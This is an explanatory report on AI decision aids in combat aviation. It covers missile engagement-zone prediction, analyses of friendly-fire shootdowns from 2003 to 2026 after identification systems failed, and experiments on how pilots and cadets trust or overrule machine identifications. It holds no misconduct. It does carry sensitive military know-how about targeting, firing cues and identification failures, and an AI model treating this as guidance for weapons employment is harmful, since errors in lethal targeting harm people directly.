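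Human pilots find prediction hard as well. Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui (2011), in *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, had 16 military fighter pilots fly simulated air combat and questioned them about what was around them, what it meant and what would happen next. The pilots were least accurate, and most overconfident, about what would happen next. The experiment did not test an AI aid, but it suggests that pilots could use help with prediction and might not catch a machine's mistakes.

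### When a missile can reach

Prediction matters for a missile shot because the target can move before the missile arrives. The size of the engagement zone depends on the missile's motor and the launching fighter's speed and height, since a missile released high and fast starts with more energy and meets thinner air. It also depends on the target's speed, height and direction, and on what the target does after the launch.

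Suppose a missile can fly 22 miles in 50 seconds. A target at 500 knots covers about 7 miles in that time. If the target keeps coming head-on, the pilot can fire from 29 miles away, because the target covers the last 7. If it turns and flies directly away at launch, the pilot has to be within 15 miles, though the limit is a little longer in practice because turning takes time. The contact at 20 miles in the invented encounter is therefore in range if it keeps coming and out of range if it turns away, but the sensor readings at launch are the same in both cases. For this reason, fighter displays commonly show more than one limit, including a shorter range within which the target can't escape by turning away.

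To calculate the zone properly, a computer has to simulate the missile's flight many times, which is slow for a cockpit. Engineers have traditionally run the simulations beforehand and stored the results in tables or fitted formulas to them. A neural network can replace these tables and formulas. In *Weapon Engagement Zone Maximum Launch Range Estimation Using a Deep Neural Network*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021) simulated 50,000 missile launches in varied conditions and trained a network to predict the maximum launch range.

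The network's predictions had a coefficient of determination of 0.99, so they accounted for 99 percent of the variance in the simulated ranges. The typical error was therefore a tenth of the ranges' standard deviation, because √0.01 = 0.1. If that standard deviation were 5 miles, the typical error would be half a mile.

An error of half a mile is small compared with the 14 miles between the two limits in the example. But the study measured the error against the simulator, so the network could still be wrong about a real missile that flies differently from the simulated one. Training on more launches also won't enable a network to predict whether a particular enemy pilot is about to turn and run.

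The software can also estimate the other aircraft's engagement zone, to show when the pilot will come within reach of its missiles. The estimate depends on what missiles that aircraft carries, and the software usually has to infer this from the aircraft's type. If the identification is wrong, the zone on the display will be the wrong size.

### Firing cues on unidentified contacts

A basic firing cue indicates, from geometry, that a missile fired now would probably reach the contact. It does not identify the contact, so it can be accurate even for an allied aircraft with a failed transponder. Centaur's cue may reflect more than geometry, since the agent learned when a shot tends to succeed. But if every opponent in its training was an enemy, as self-play would suggest, that training would not have taught it to hold fire on friendly aircraft.

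Designers could prevent the confusion by withholding the cue until someone with authority has declared the contact hostile. Failing that, they could tie the cue to an evidence rule like the F-35's "ROE assistant". The companies mention neither safeguard in their announcements about the Gripen flights, and neither was needed because the tests involved one known opponent.

Without such a link, a prediction can make an ambiguous contact look like a threat. In a second version of the invented encounter, the contact at 20 miles is still labelled "unknown". The display draws its predicted path straight towards the pilot, as it would for an airliner on the same course, and adds a ring showing that the contact could fire from 15 miles. At the same closing speed as before, the contact will reach that range in 18 seconds. A pilot planning to fire at 10 miles would have had 35 seconds to ask the controller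 for a second source. The ring cuts that time roughly in half, although there is no new information about who the contact is. The pilot is hurrying because of a guess if the software doesn't know the aircraft's type and has assumed the longest-range missile it might carry.

A good prediction can also give the pilot more time. If the contact is of a known type whose missiles reach only 8 miles, the pilot has 43 seconds before coming within range and can wait for the controller. An agent that takes over the manoeuvring might also help by freeing the pilot to check an identification. Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, told TWZ that it opens up "a lot of free brain power" for the pilot to do other things.

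In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) studied how pilots use the attention this frees. During live air combat manoeuvres, the researchers simulated an autonomous agent's control of the aircraft while participants worked on other combat tasks. Participants sometimes had a system designed to help them divide their attention between those tasks and monitoring the agent. The researchers measured participants' gaze, task performance, workload and trust in the agent. With the attention system, performance and trust rose and workload fell.

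This gives Segertoft's argument some support, although the improvement came from the attention system, not from handing over the controls. The agents also only manoeuvred the aircraft, so the experiment didn't test whether pilots would use spare attention to question a firing cue. The rise in trust could be an improvement or a new danger, depending on whether the participants had previously trusted the agent too little or too much. Highland, Schnell and colleagues, in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, measured signs of trust during live flight but left it to future work to separate appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust.

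## Friendly fire after identification systems failed, 2003 to 2026

No pilot is publicly known to have fired on the wrong aircraft because a learned model misidentified it. The nearest evidence comes from six incidents between 2003 and 2026 in which people attacked, or seem to have attacked, their own side, mostly after older identification equipment failed or misled them. Nothing public suggests that machine learning played a part in any of them. Missile crews on the ground or at sea fired in three of the incidents, and fighter pilots fired, or appear to have fired, in the other three.

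The main questions about each incident are what the system showed the shooter, what evidence contradicted it, how much time there was, and what investigators concluded. Good public answers to most of these questions are available for two of the six incidents. Most of the answers are still missing for the two incidents from 2026.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004.

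The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, was coming straight at them. The Patriot's computer identified such missiles by fixed flight criteria, without machine learning, and the Tornado met those criteria. The crew's IFF interrogator got no reply from the Tornado. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed without the aircrew knowing. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for an older, unencrypted IFF mode, but a failed transponder would not have answered in that mode either.

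Iraq's air force wasn't flying, which was the best evidence that the track was not an anti-radiation missile. Those missiles usually come from aircraft, so one was very unlikely, even if the track resembled one. The Patriot's criteria didn't account for this because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board counted that among the causes. In the terms of NATO's identification process, the software had a description of the threat but no force mix.

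The crew also lacked the wider air picture. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the board, if they had held fire, the Tornado would have changed course and the computer would probably have reclassified it. That was harder to see at the time, and a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has a strong reason not to wait. The Army had also trained this crew to fire early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms.

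Because the computer had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the safeguards for aircraft no longer covered it. The rules in 2003 let a crew fire on such a missile in self-defence, so a hold on firing at aircraft, like the one in 1991, wouldn't have saved the Tornado.

The term "automation bias" fits this case only loosely, because the crew had very little other evidence to disregard. They relied on the system, as they were trained to, in a situation where it was unreliable.

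### A ballistic missile that did not exist

Ten days later, on 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the battery had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, gives a fuller account in his book *Army of None* (2018). The system showed an incoming ballistic missile, but there was none. Interference between several Patriot radars operating close together may have created the false track. The battery's headquarters told it to bring its launchers to "ready", which the people involved understood as preparation, with the decision to fire still to come. But the computer was in automatic mode, so it could fire on a ballistic missile by itself once a launcher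 was ready.

Other sensors, including satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors, would normally have picked up a real launch too. It is unclear whether anyone had time to check, since a short-range ballistic missile flies for only a few minutes and the crew would have had only part of that time.

The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's wartime performance in 2005. It found that IFF had worked very poorly and that the various air-defence systems did not share and match their tracks as people had assumed. It also found that the Patriot ran largely automatically, with crews who had learned to trust its software. The system was designed this way because a heavy missile attack would leave little time for anything else, and the batteries did stop most or all of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged. But there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The coalition flew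 about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, creating millions of opportunities for the Patriots to misjudge a friendly aircraft.

If there were two million such occasions, the two shootdowns, which killed three people, would amount to only one fatal error per million. Testers could hardly have confirmed such a low rate beforehand. To be 95 percent confident that errors are rarer than one in a million, they would need about three million independent trials in a row without an error.

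### An F-16 pilot fires on a Patriot

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot flying to a mission near Baghdad fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. Central Command announced the attack in a few sentences, reported no injuries and opened an investigation, but it seems never to have published detailed findings. Press accounts at the time reported that the pilot's equipment had warned of a radar locked onto the aircraft, and that the strike damaged the Patriot's radar. The public record does not show what information the pilot's equipment gave about that radar, how long the pilot had to respond, or whether the pilot knew where the friendly batteries were.

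The equipment was presumably a radar warning receiver, which compares incoming pulses with a stored library and shows the pilot the closest match. It is meant to warn of danger, and even a friendly radar can be dangerous. A Patriot had just killed a British crew, so an American pilot had reason to fear being tracked by one. The pilot may have been correctly warned of danger but mistaken about whose radar it was.

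Of the 2003 incidents, this one is closest to the F-35 test, because a fighter pilot acted on a signal from an emitter. But a better classifier might not have helped much. US forces could readily record the Patriot's signals, so a shortage of examples probably didn't cause the error. If the receiver identified the radar correctly, the missing information was the battery's location. Nobody died in this incident, but people did die in the attacks by pilots in 1994, 2002 and later in March 2003 that led to prosecutions or inquests.

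### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet that had been refuelling others, moments after its two crew members ejected. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which the Houthi movement in Yemen was firing at the ships that night.

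The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with the names and many of the conclusions blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and a report in Marine Corps Times describe its findings in detail. The cruiser's Aegis weapon system is heavily automated, but neither account mentions AI, and the faults the investigators listed were in radios, displays and conventional software.

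According to Marine Corps Times, the two jets were labeled "unknown" when they should have been labeled "friendly". Several systems that might have corrected this were in poor condition. The IFF display sometimes showed stale replies and sometimes failed to show Mode 5 replies at all. Replies also failed to match tracks in the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. This is another failure at the association step, since a friendly reply can't correct a track's label if the software can't attach it to that track.

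Link 16 had been dropping out for weeks. That night it went down at about 6 p.m. and was restored just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots, but the investigators also listed a fault involving the messages each participant sends to report its position and identity. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. Some of the ship's tracks may therefore have been only minutes old, with no history to show that they had begun as friendly aircraft.

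The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, which affected how they interpreted a missing reply. As a hypothetical example, suppose one contact in ten near the carrier is hostile, and hostile contacts never send a valid reply. If the system displays replies from 95 percent of friendly contacts, a contact with no displayed reply has a 69 percent chance of being hostile. If it displays replies from only half of them, the chance is 18 percent. In the second case, a crew that believes the IFF is working would think such a contact is probably hostile, although it is probably friendly.

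Observers on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, a silent contact heading for the carrier would almost certainly have been an enemy, however badly the IFF was working.

People in the strike group had evidence against the label, but it didn't reach the captain in a form he could use. Several of the ship's sailors later told investigators about frequent IFF failures, which nobody had properly reported up the chain of command. The carrier was conducting flight operations, so its crew knew that jets were still coming in. The track's speed might also have been a clue, because a jet about to land on a carrier flies much more slowly than a cruise missile. Neither press account gives the speed the ship's crew saw.

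They also do not say how long the captain had before the first shot. Both shots came within about a minute. Around the time of the first, the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on what had been thought to be a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. In US fire-control terms, "hold fire" includes destroying missiles already in flight, so a quick order might have prevented the second crew's close call. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but never fired on it.

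The night was confusing for other reasons too. The strike group had just made its first attack on Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors about it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how the air picture quickly filled with returning friendly aircraft while other tracks also needed attention.

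The investigators acknowledged the broken equipment but judged that the captain made the wrong decision given all the information available to him. They called his decision to engage "neither responsible nor prudent", and added that people at several levels could have prevented it. They reasoned in part that he could have understood the equipment and training problems beforehand and reduced them. The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

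The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), places less blame on the equipment. It cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members stepping in to stop a mistake) on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the strike group, but does not mention IFF or Link 16. The officers who briefed reporters did discuss both systems, and one said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the incident.

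One of those officers also told reporters that the IFF problem affected other types of ship besides cruisers. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting, and there is no public sign that any of the others shot down a friendly jet, so the IFF problem alone is unlikely to explain what the Gettysburg did. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that night's attack, so its crew had less chance than others to learn where friendly jets would be and when.

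### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The statement does not specify whether the missiles that hit the F-15Es came from the ground or from another aircraft.

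More specific accounts come from unnamed sources and outside observers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a single pilot who fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). One of them said that an Iranian drone had recently got through Kuwait's defences and killed six US troops at a port. Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the F-15Es flying towards them. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones.

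TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) judges from video of the falling jets that the missiles came from behind and had fairly small warheads, and raises the possibility that they were heat-seeking. A heat-seeking missile sends out no radar signal, so the F-15E crews may not have known they were under attack, whereas the Super Hornet crews in the Red Sea saw the missiles coming at them.

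If that assessment is right, the shots were probably at short range. It was about 7 a.m. and light, so the Kuwaiti pilot may have been able to see the aircraft itself and not only a symbol on the display. The F-15E has two engines and two tail fins, as does the MiG-29, which Iran flies, so a quick look might have seemed to confirm a mistaken expectation of an Iranian aircraft. This is guesswork, but the cockpit display may not have been the only cause of the error.

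The pilot more likely identified the whole formation once and acted on that identification three times than misjudged each of the three jets separately. If each judgement had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong in only one in a thousand such encounters. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted three friendly jets in a short time, probably for the same reasons.

Nobody has said publicly what the Kuwaiti pilot's display showed, whether the F-15Es' transponders replied, whether a controller had declared the jets hostile, or how long the pilot had to decide. A former US Air Force pilot called the loss "perplexing" because allied pilots train in procedures to prevent this kind of mistake.

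Central Command refused to discuss the Kuwaiti aircraft's role during the investigation, and no findings seem to have appeared since. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that US Congressional Research Service data list all three jets as friendly-fire losses. The data confirm the official classification but do not explain the cause.

Some commentators have drawn lessons about AI from the shootdown. New Lines Magazine, for example, titled its article *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. No evidence has emerged that AI was involved. The press reports describe a person launching the missiles from an F/A-18, a type Kuwait acquired in the early 1990s.

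### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. Its pilot ejected off the coast of Oman, and an unmanned boat picked him up. Central Command said it was investigating the cause. President Trump told reporters that the aircraft might have been hit or had a mechanical problem, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*.

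Early reports, including i24NEWS's *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (2026), suggested that Iran had shot down the F-16. Iran's Mehr News Agency claimed that an Iranian air-defence system had shot the jet down, then withdrew the story as inaccurate. Iran's military headquarters claimed that another American F-16 had hit it by mistake, citing Iranian air-defence data that nobody outside Iran has checked.

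American officials gave a similar account, though not on the record. The Yeshiva World's *FRIENDLY FIRE* (2026) relays an Air & Space Forces Magazine report, based on officials familiar with the preliminary investigation, that another US fighter had apparently shot the F-16 down. On the evening of 5 December, Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026) cited a New York Times report that Central Command was looking into friendly fire. Central Command had not officially concluded that friendly fire was the cause.

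The Iranian claim adds little to the American one, because both emerged on the same Saturday and one may have influenced the other. Iran also had a reason to promote the story. The headquarters presented the incident as a sign of "disarray" in the US command, according to Shafaq News' *Iran*. But by making the claim, Iran gave up credit for shooting down an American fighter. The American officials are the better source, because their account embarrasses their own side, but they are unnamed and the investigation had barely begun. Friendly fire by another US fighter is the most likely explanation so far.

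If investigators confirm that one US fighter pilot fired on another, this will be the incident that most resembles the invented encounter at 20 miles. Both aircraft would normally carry IFF and might share a data link. No report has mentioned AI, and the important facts are all missing, including the range, the label on the shooter's display, and whether the shooter asked for a second source.

### Equipment, shared information and judgement

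These incidents involve failures of equipment, information sharing and judgement. The Tornado's faulty transponder is an example of equipment failure. Information sharing fails when someone on the shooter's side knows a crucial fact that the shooter doesn't. Judgement fails when the shooter or a commander makes a bad decision with the information available.

| Incident | Equipment | Shared information | Judgement |
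|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Transponder probably dead; missile criteria too broad | Battery lacked the wider air picture | Crew fired quickly, in line with its training |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Apparently a false missile track | Unclear | Launchers made ready in automatic mode |
| Patriot radar, 2003 | Unclear | Pilot may not have known where friendly batteries were | Unclear |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faults in IFF, Link 16 and radar | Crew on watch unaware of IFF faults and of jets still flying | Captain's decision wrong, according to the Navy; late cease-fire |
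| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently one wrong identification, three shots |
| Hormuz, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the Tornado and Gettysburg cases have enough detail to separate the causes. In both, the IFF failure meant that a friendly aircraft showed no reply on the screen, and a second mistake led to it being treated as a threat. In the Tornado case, the threat criteria ignored what Iraq was actually flying, and in the Gettysburg case, the mistake was believing that all friendly aircraft had landed. Both shootdowns would probably have been prevented by working IFF, or by passing on what others on the same side already knew, that a friendly jet was on its way back.

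A better classifier would have helped more in the Tornado case than in the Gettysburg case. Software that took account of how unlikely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was might well have rejected that label for the Tornado. On the Gettysburg, a learned model would have received the same stale replies and mismatched tracks as everyone else, and it could have been just as wrong. It would have needed a way to detect that its inputs were failing. A program could do this by comparing the IFF replies with the list of aircraft that the carrier had launched and checking whether too many had gone silent.

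Judgement is harder to separate from the other factors, partly because investigators know the outcome. The British board attributed the Patriot crew's decision largely to its training, its rules and the software's criteria, while the US Navy concluded that the Gettysburg's captain had decided wrongly. They may have differed partly because the British board was investigating an ally's soldiers and the Navy was investigating a ship's commander. The situations were also different. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and almost nothing to check the symbol against, whereas the Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks before its captain had to rely on it.

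## Experiments on following a machine's identification

Investigators study shootdowns because something went wrong, so these cases can't show how often people follow a wrong label or rightly overrule one. Experimenters can count both because they know what each aircraft is and decide when the machine mislabels one.

### Nine thousand people with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a picture that hid some of the features. After they answered, an AI algorithm or a human analyst usually offered an identification, and they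 could change their answer. Each adviser was described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of its source or description, and participants didn't know this. They changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, but that figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted participants in half the rounds, however skilled they were. If they changed their answer only when contradicted, they did so in about 46 percent of the rounds in which the advice contradicted them.

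Participants had little to lose by deferring to random advice as often as they did. In practice they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, and they had seen this in their feedback. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how experience with AI affects how often people switch their answers. They scored each participant's background on exposure to AI, programming experience, use of AI products and two quiz questions about AI. After AI advice, people with the least background switched 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. They suggest that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overrate it,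 and people who know more have learned its limits.

The rise and fall is only a few percentage points, and few people scored near the top of the scale. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. A switch can also correct a wrong answer. Horowitz and Kahn have more direct evidence in a separate analysis of people who did badly during practice. It counts only switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among people with little AI background, about half of these switches were corrections, the share expected if they had been guessing and switched blindly. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were corrections.

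How far this carries over to a cockpit depends on what the pilot can see. A participant who looked carefully at an easier picture could check the adviser's answer against the wings and tail. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, and the participant sometimes had no way to check. Those rounds are more like identifying an aircraft beyond visual range, and the rate of switching in them was three or four percentage points higher.

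### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to determine the answer.

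The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the AI's advice in 8.3 percent of the rounds in which it was wrong, and the public in 18.2 percent.

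The researchers also report that cadets and the public rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds. They conclude that whatever kept the cadets from following bad advice did not help them accept good advice. The counts behind these percentages make that doubtful. The AI was presumably right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers counted 229 rejections. For the public, they counted 718 rejections in about 796 rounds where the AI was presumably right. Taken literally, both groups rejected about nine in ten correct identifications. More likely, the count includes people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer, in which case it is a poor measure of distrust of AI.

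The result on wrong advice is more robust, but its cause isn't clear. The cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice compared with the public's 52 percent, so they may have rejected wrong answers because they could see that the tail was the wrong shape, whatever their attitude to AI. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets three years later.

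The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but this may not explain their results. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for whether each participant was a cadet or a member of the public. However, they tested only for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the adviser's description as calibrated trust. Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it was described as still undergoing testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent). But the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so paying attention to testing, which is generally a good habit, made the cadets more likely to follow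 a bad adviser when it was described as well tested. A pilot who hears that an identification model has been thoroughly tested also can't tell whether it is accurate unless somebody publishes the results.

### What each error costs

A pilot can follow a wrong label or reject a right one. Either can end in friendly fire, depending on what the label was.

| | Label is "hostile" | Label is "friendly" |
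|---|---|---|
| Pilot follows a wrong label | May fire on a friend | May let an enemy come within range |
| Pilot rejects a right label | May let an enemy come within range | May fire on a friend |

Automation bias gets most of the attention, but people can also kill friendly forces and civilians when they distrust a correct identification. Kahn and colleagues cite the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

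Warning pilots to be sceptical of an aid will make them less likely to follow it when it is wrong, but more likely to reject it when it is right. Suppose the only possible answers are friend and enemy, a pilot working alone identifies 80 percent of contacts correctly, an aid identifies 95 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Over 10,000 contacts, the aid will be wrong and the pilot right 400 times (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.8), and the pilot will be wrong and the aid right 1,900 times (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.95). Both will be wrong 100 times.

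A pilot who always follows the aid makes 500 mistakes, and one who never follows it makes 2,000. If a sceptical pilot rejects half of the 400 wrong labels but also a tenth of the 1,900 right ones, that avoids 200 mistakes and adds 190. The total is 490, only 10 fewer than by always following the aid. To improve on always following it, a pilot has to reject wrong labels at more than 4.75 times the rate of right ones (1,900/400).

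If firing on a friend is much worse than letting an enemy go, a pilot may reasonably accept more mistakes overall in exchange for firing on fewer friends. The pilot should then be sceptical mainly of "hostile" labels. The surveys can't show whether people do this, because the researchers grouped "friendly" and "hostile" advice together.

### French aircrew choosing between a person and an AI

Pilots often have to decide which of two conflicting sources to believe. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, studied this with 37 French student military pilots and 37 experienced pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons. The task was an imagined attack on a ground target near friendly troops. A human controller on the ground supplied one satellite image of the target, and an autonomous drone with AI supplied another that showed a different place. The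 screen showed each source's reliability as 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent. Each participant made 64 choices between the images, with five seconds for each choice.

The researchers paired the images so that neither looked more like the target. There was no right answer, and they measured how often people chose the human.

| Stated reliability | Students chose the human | Experienced aircrew chose the human |
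|---|---|---|
| Human higher | 76% | 89% |
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI higher | 37% | 28% |

When the AI and the human were equally reliable, the experienced aircrew favoured the human, although Marchand and colleagues had expected them to favour the AI. The students leaned the same way, but weakly enough that it could be chance (p = 0.07). The difference between the groups could also be chance (p = 0.08), so the experiment doesn't establish that experience strengthens the preference.

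When the AI had the better rating, the experienced aircrew still chose the human 28 percent of the time. That was probably a mistake, though choosing the human when the ratings are equal isn't. The mistake is larger than the ratings suggest, because the two sources disagree. Suppose the AI is 90 percent reliable and the human 70 percent, their errors are independent, and they can't both be right when they point to different places. The chance that only the AI is right is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the chance that only the human is right is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the chance that neither is right is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. These add up to 0.37, so when the sources disagree, the AI is right 73 percent of the time, the human 19 percent and neither 8 percent, which makes the AI nearly four times as likely to be right as the human.

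The same calculation shows a weakness in the experiment. When two sources are each 20 percent reliable and they disagree, both are wrong two-thirds of the time. A pilot should then hold fire, but the participants had to pick one of the two images. The experiment therefore could not test whether aircrew would refuse to attack when both sources are bad, which matters more than which source they prefer.

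The preference for the human may come from familiarity, since the experienced aircrew had flown this kind of mission with human controllers, whereas the AI drone was fictional. In air combat, the human and machine sources are also harder to separate. A controller who calls a contact hostile may be reading a label from the same network that feeds the pilot's display, and a pilot who prefers the human voice would then be trusting the machine without knowing it.

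### A confidence score in an F-16 simulator

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used a setup closer to a fighter's fused display. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE, a flight simulator manufacturer that paid for the study. Fourteen military pilots, most with a fighter background, and 14 people with almost no flying experience used an F-16 simulator to direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. In each mission they had to sort five tracks into real targets and decoys.

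A tablet in the cockpit combined sensor readings from the uncrewed aircraft into one confidence score for each track. Participants had orders to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open each aircraft's readings to check the combined score. After each decision, they learned from a message whether they had been right.

Each participant flew four missions, in which the score was accurate for all, some or none of the tracks. On a scale of 1 to 5, average trust was 3.82 in the missions where the recommendations were good or started well, and 2.37 in those where they were bad or started badly. Participants also followed the recommendations more and sorted the tracks more accurately in the first group of missions.

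So people can learn within minutes that an aid is failing, but these conditions made it easy because the failures came one after another and the message showed each one immediately. A pilot who fires beyond visual range may not find out what the target was until after landing, which is too late if it was a friend.

The order of the failures also seems to have mattered. Trust stayed high when the recommendations began well and then went wrong, and stayed low when they began badly and improved. The first pattern is the dangerous one for identification. A model may do well for the first week of a war, and the pilots may then keep trusting it after the enemy switches to radar modes it wasn't trained on. The finding needs to be replicated, because the paper's text and table give different sequences of good and bad recommendations for two of the four missions. The trust scores fit the sequences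 in the text.

Scielzo and Lin don't compare how often pilots and novices followed the recommendations, but they report that the pilots were more inclined to trust technology in general (3.96 out of 5, against 3.58 for the novices). The pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so flying experience may not explain the difference.

### One unreliable drone among four

If one machine in a group keeps making mistakes, people may stop trusting the others. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues tested it on 13 current and retired fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*). The pilots watched four uncrewed aircraft for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios one aircraft was unreliable, and in the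 other two all four worked perfectly.

The pilots did not lose significant trust in the reliable aircraft when one of the others was unreliable, but they reported a higher workload. Giving the aircraft different names and supposed capabilities, which might have helped the pilots tell them apart, made no clear difference.

Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a pull-down effect. In a simple paired comparison of that size, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in trust only if it were large, about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs repeating and warned against relying on a single study.

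Judging each machine separately also makes sense only when the machines' faults are independent. A pilot has no reason to doubt three drones because a fourth has a damaged antenna, but if that drone misidentifies a radar because of a fault in its learned model, and all four carry the same model, the pilot ought to lose trust in all of them. To distinguish these cases, the pilot would need to know why the drone was wrong, and the wrong label alone isn't enough to tell. The pilots in Lyons's simulator were watching for errors in individual aircraft.

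### Believing an aid and relying on it

Several of these studies measured trust by asking people about it, but the trust people report in an aid only imperfectly predicts how they use it. Scielzo and Lin found no significant relationship between trust ratings entered on the tablet during the mission and how often people followed the recommendations. Trust reported in a questionnaire after the mission did correlate with compliance, at 0.48, which means it accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in compliance.

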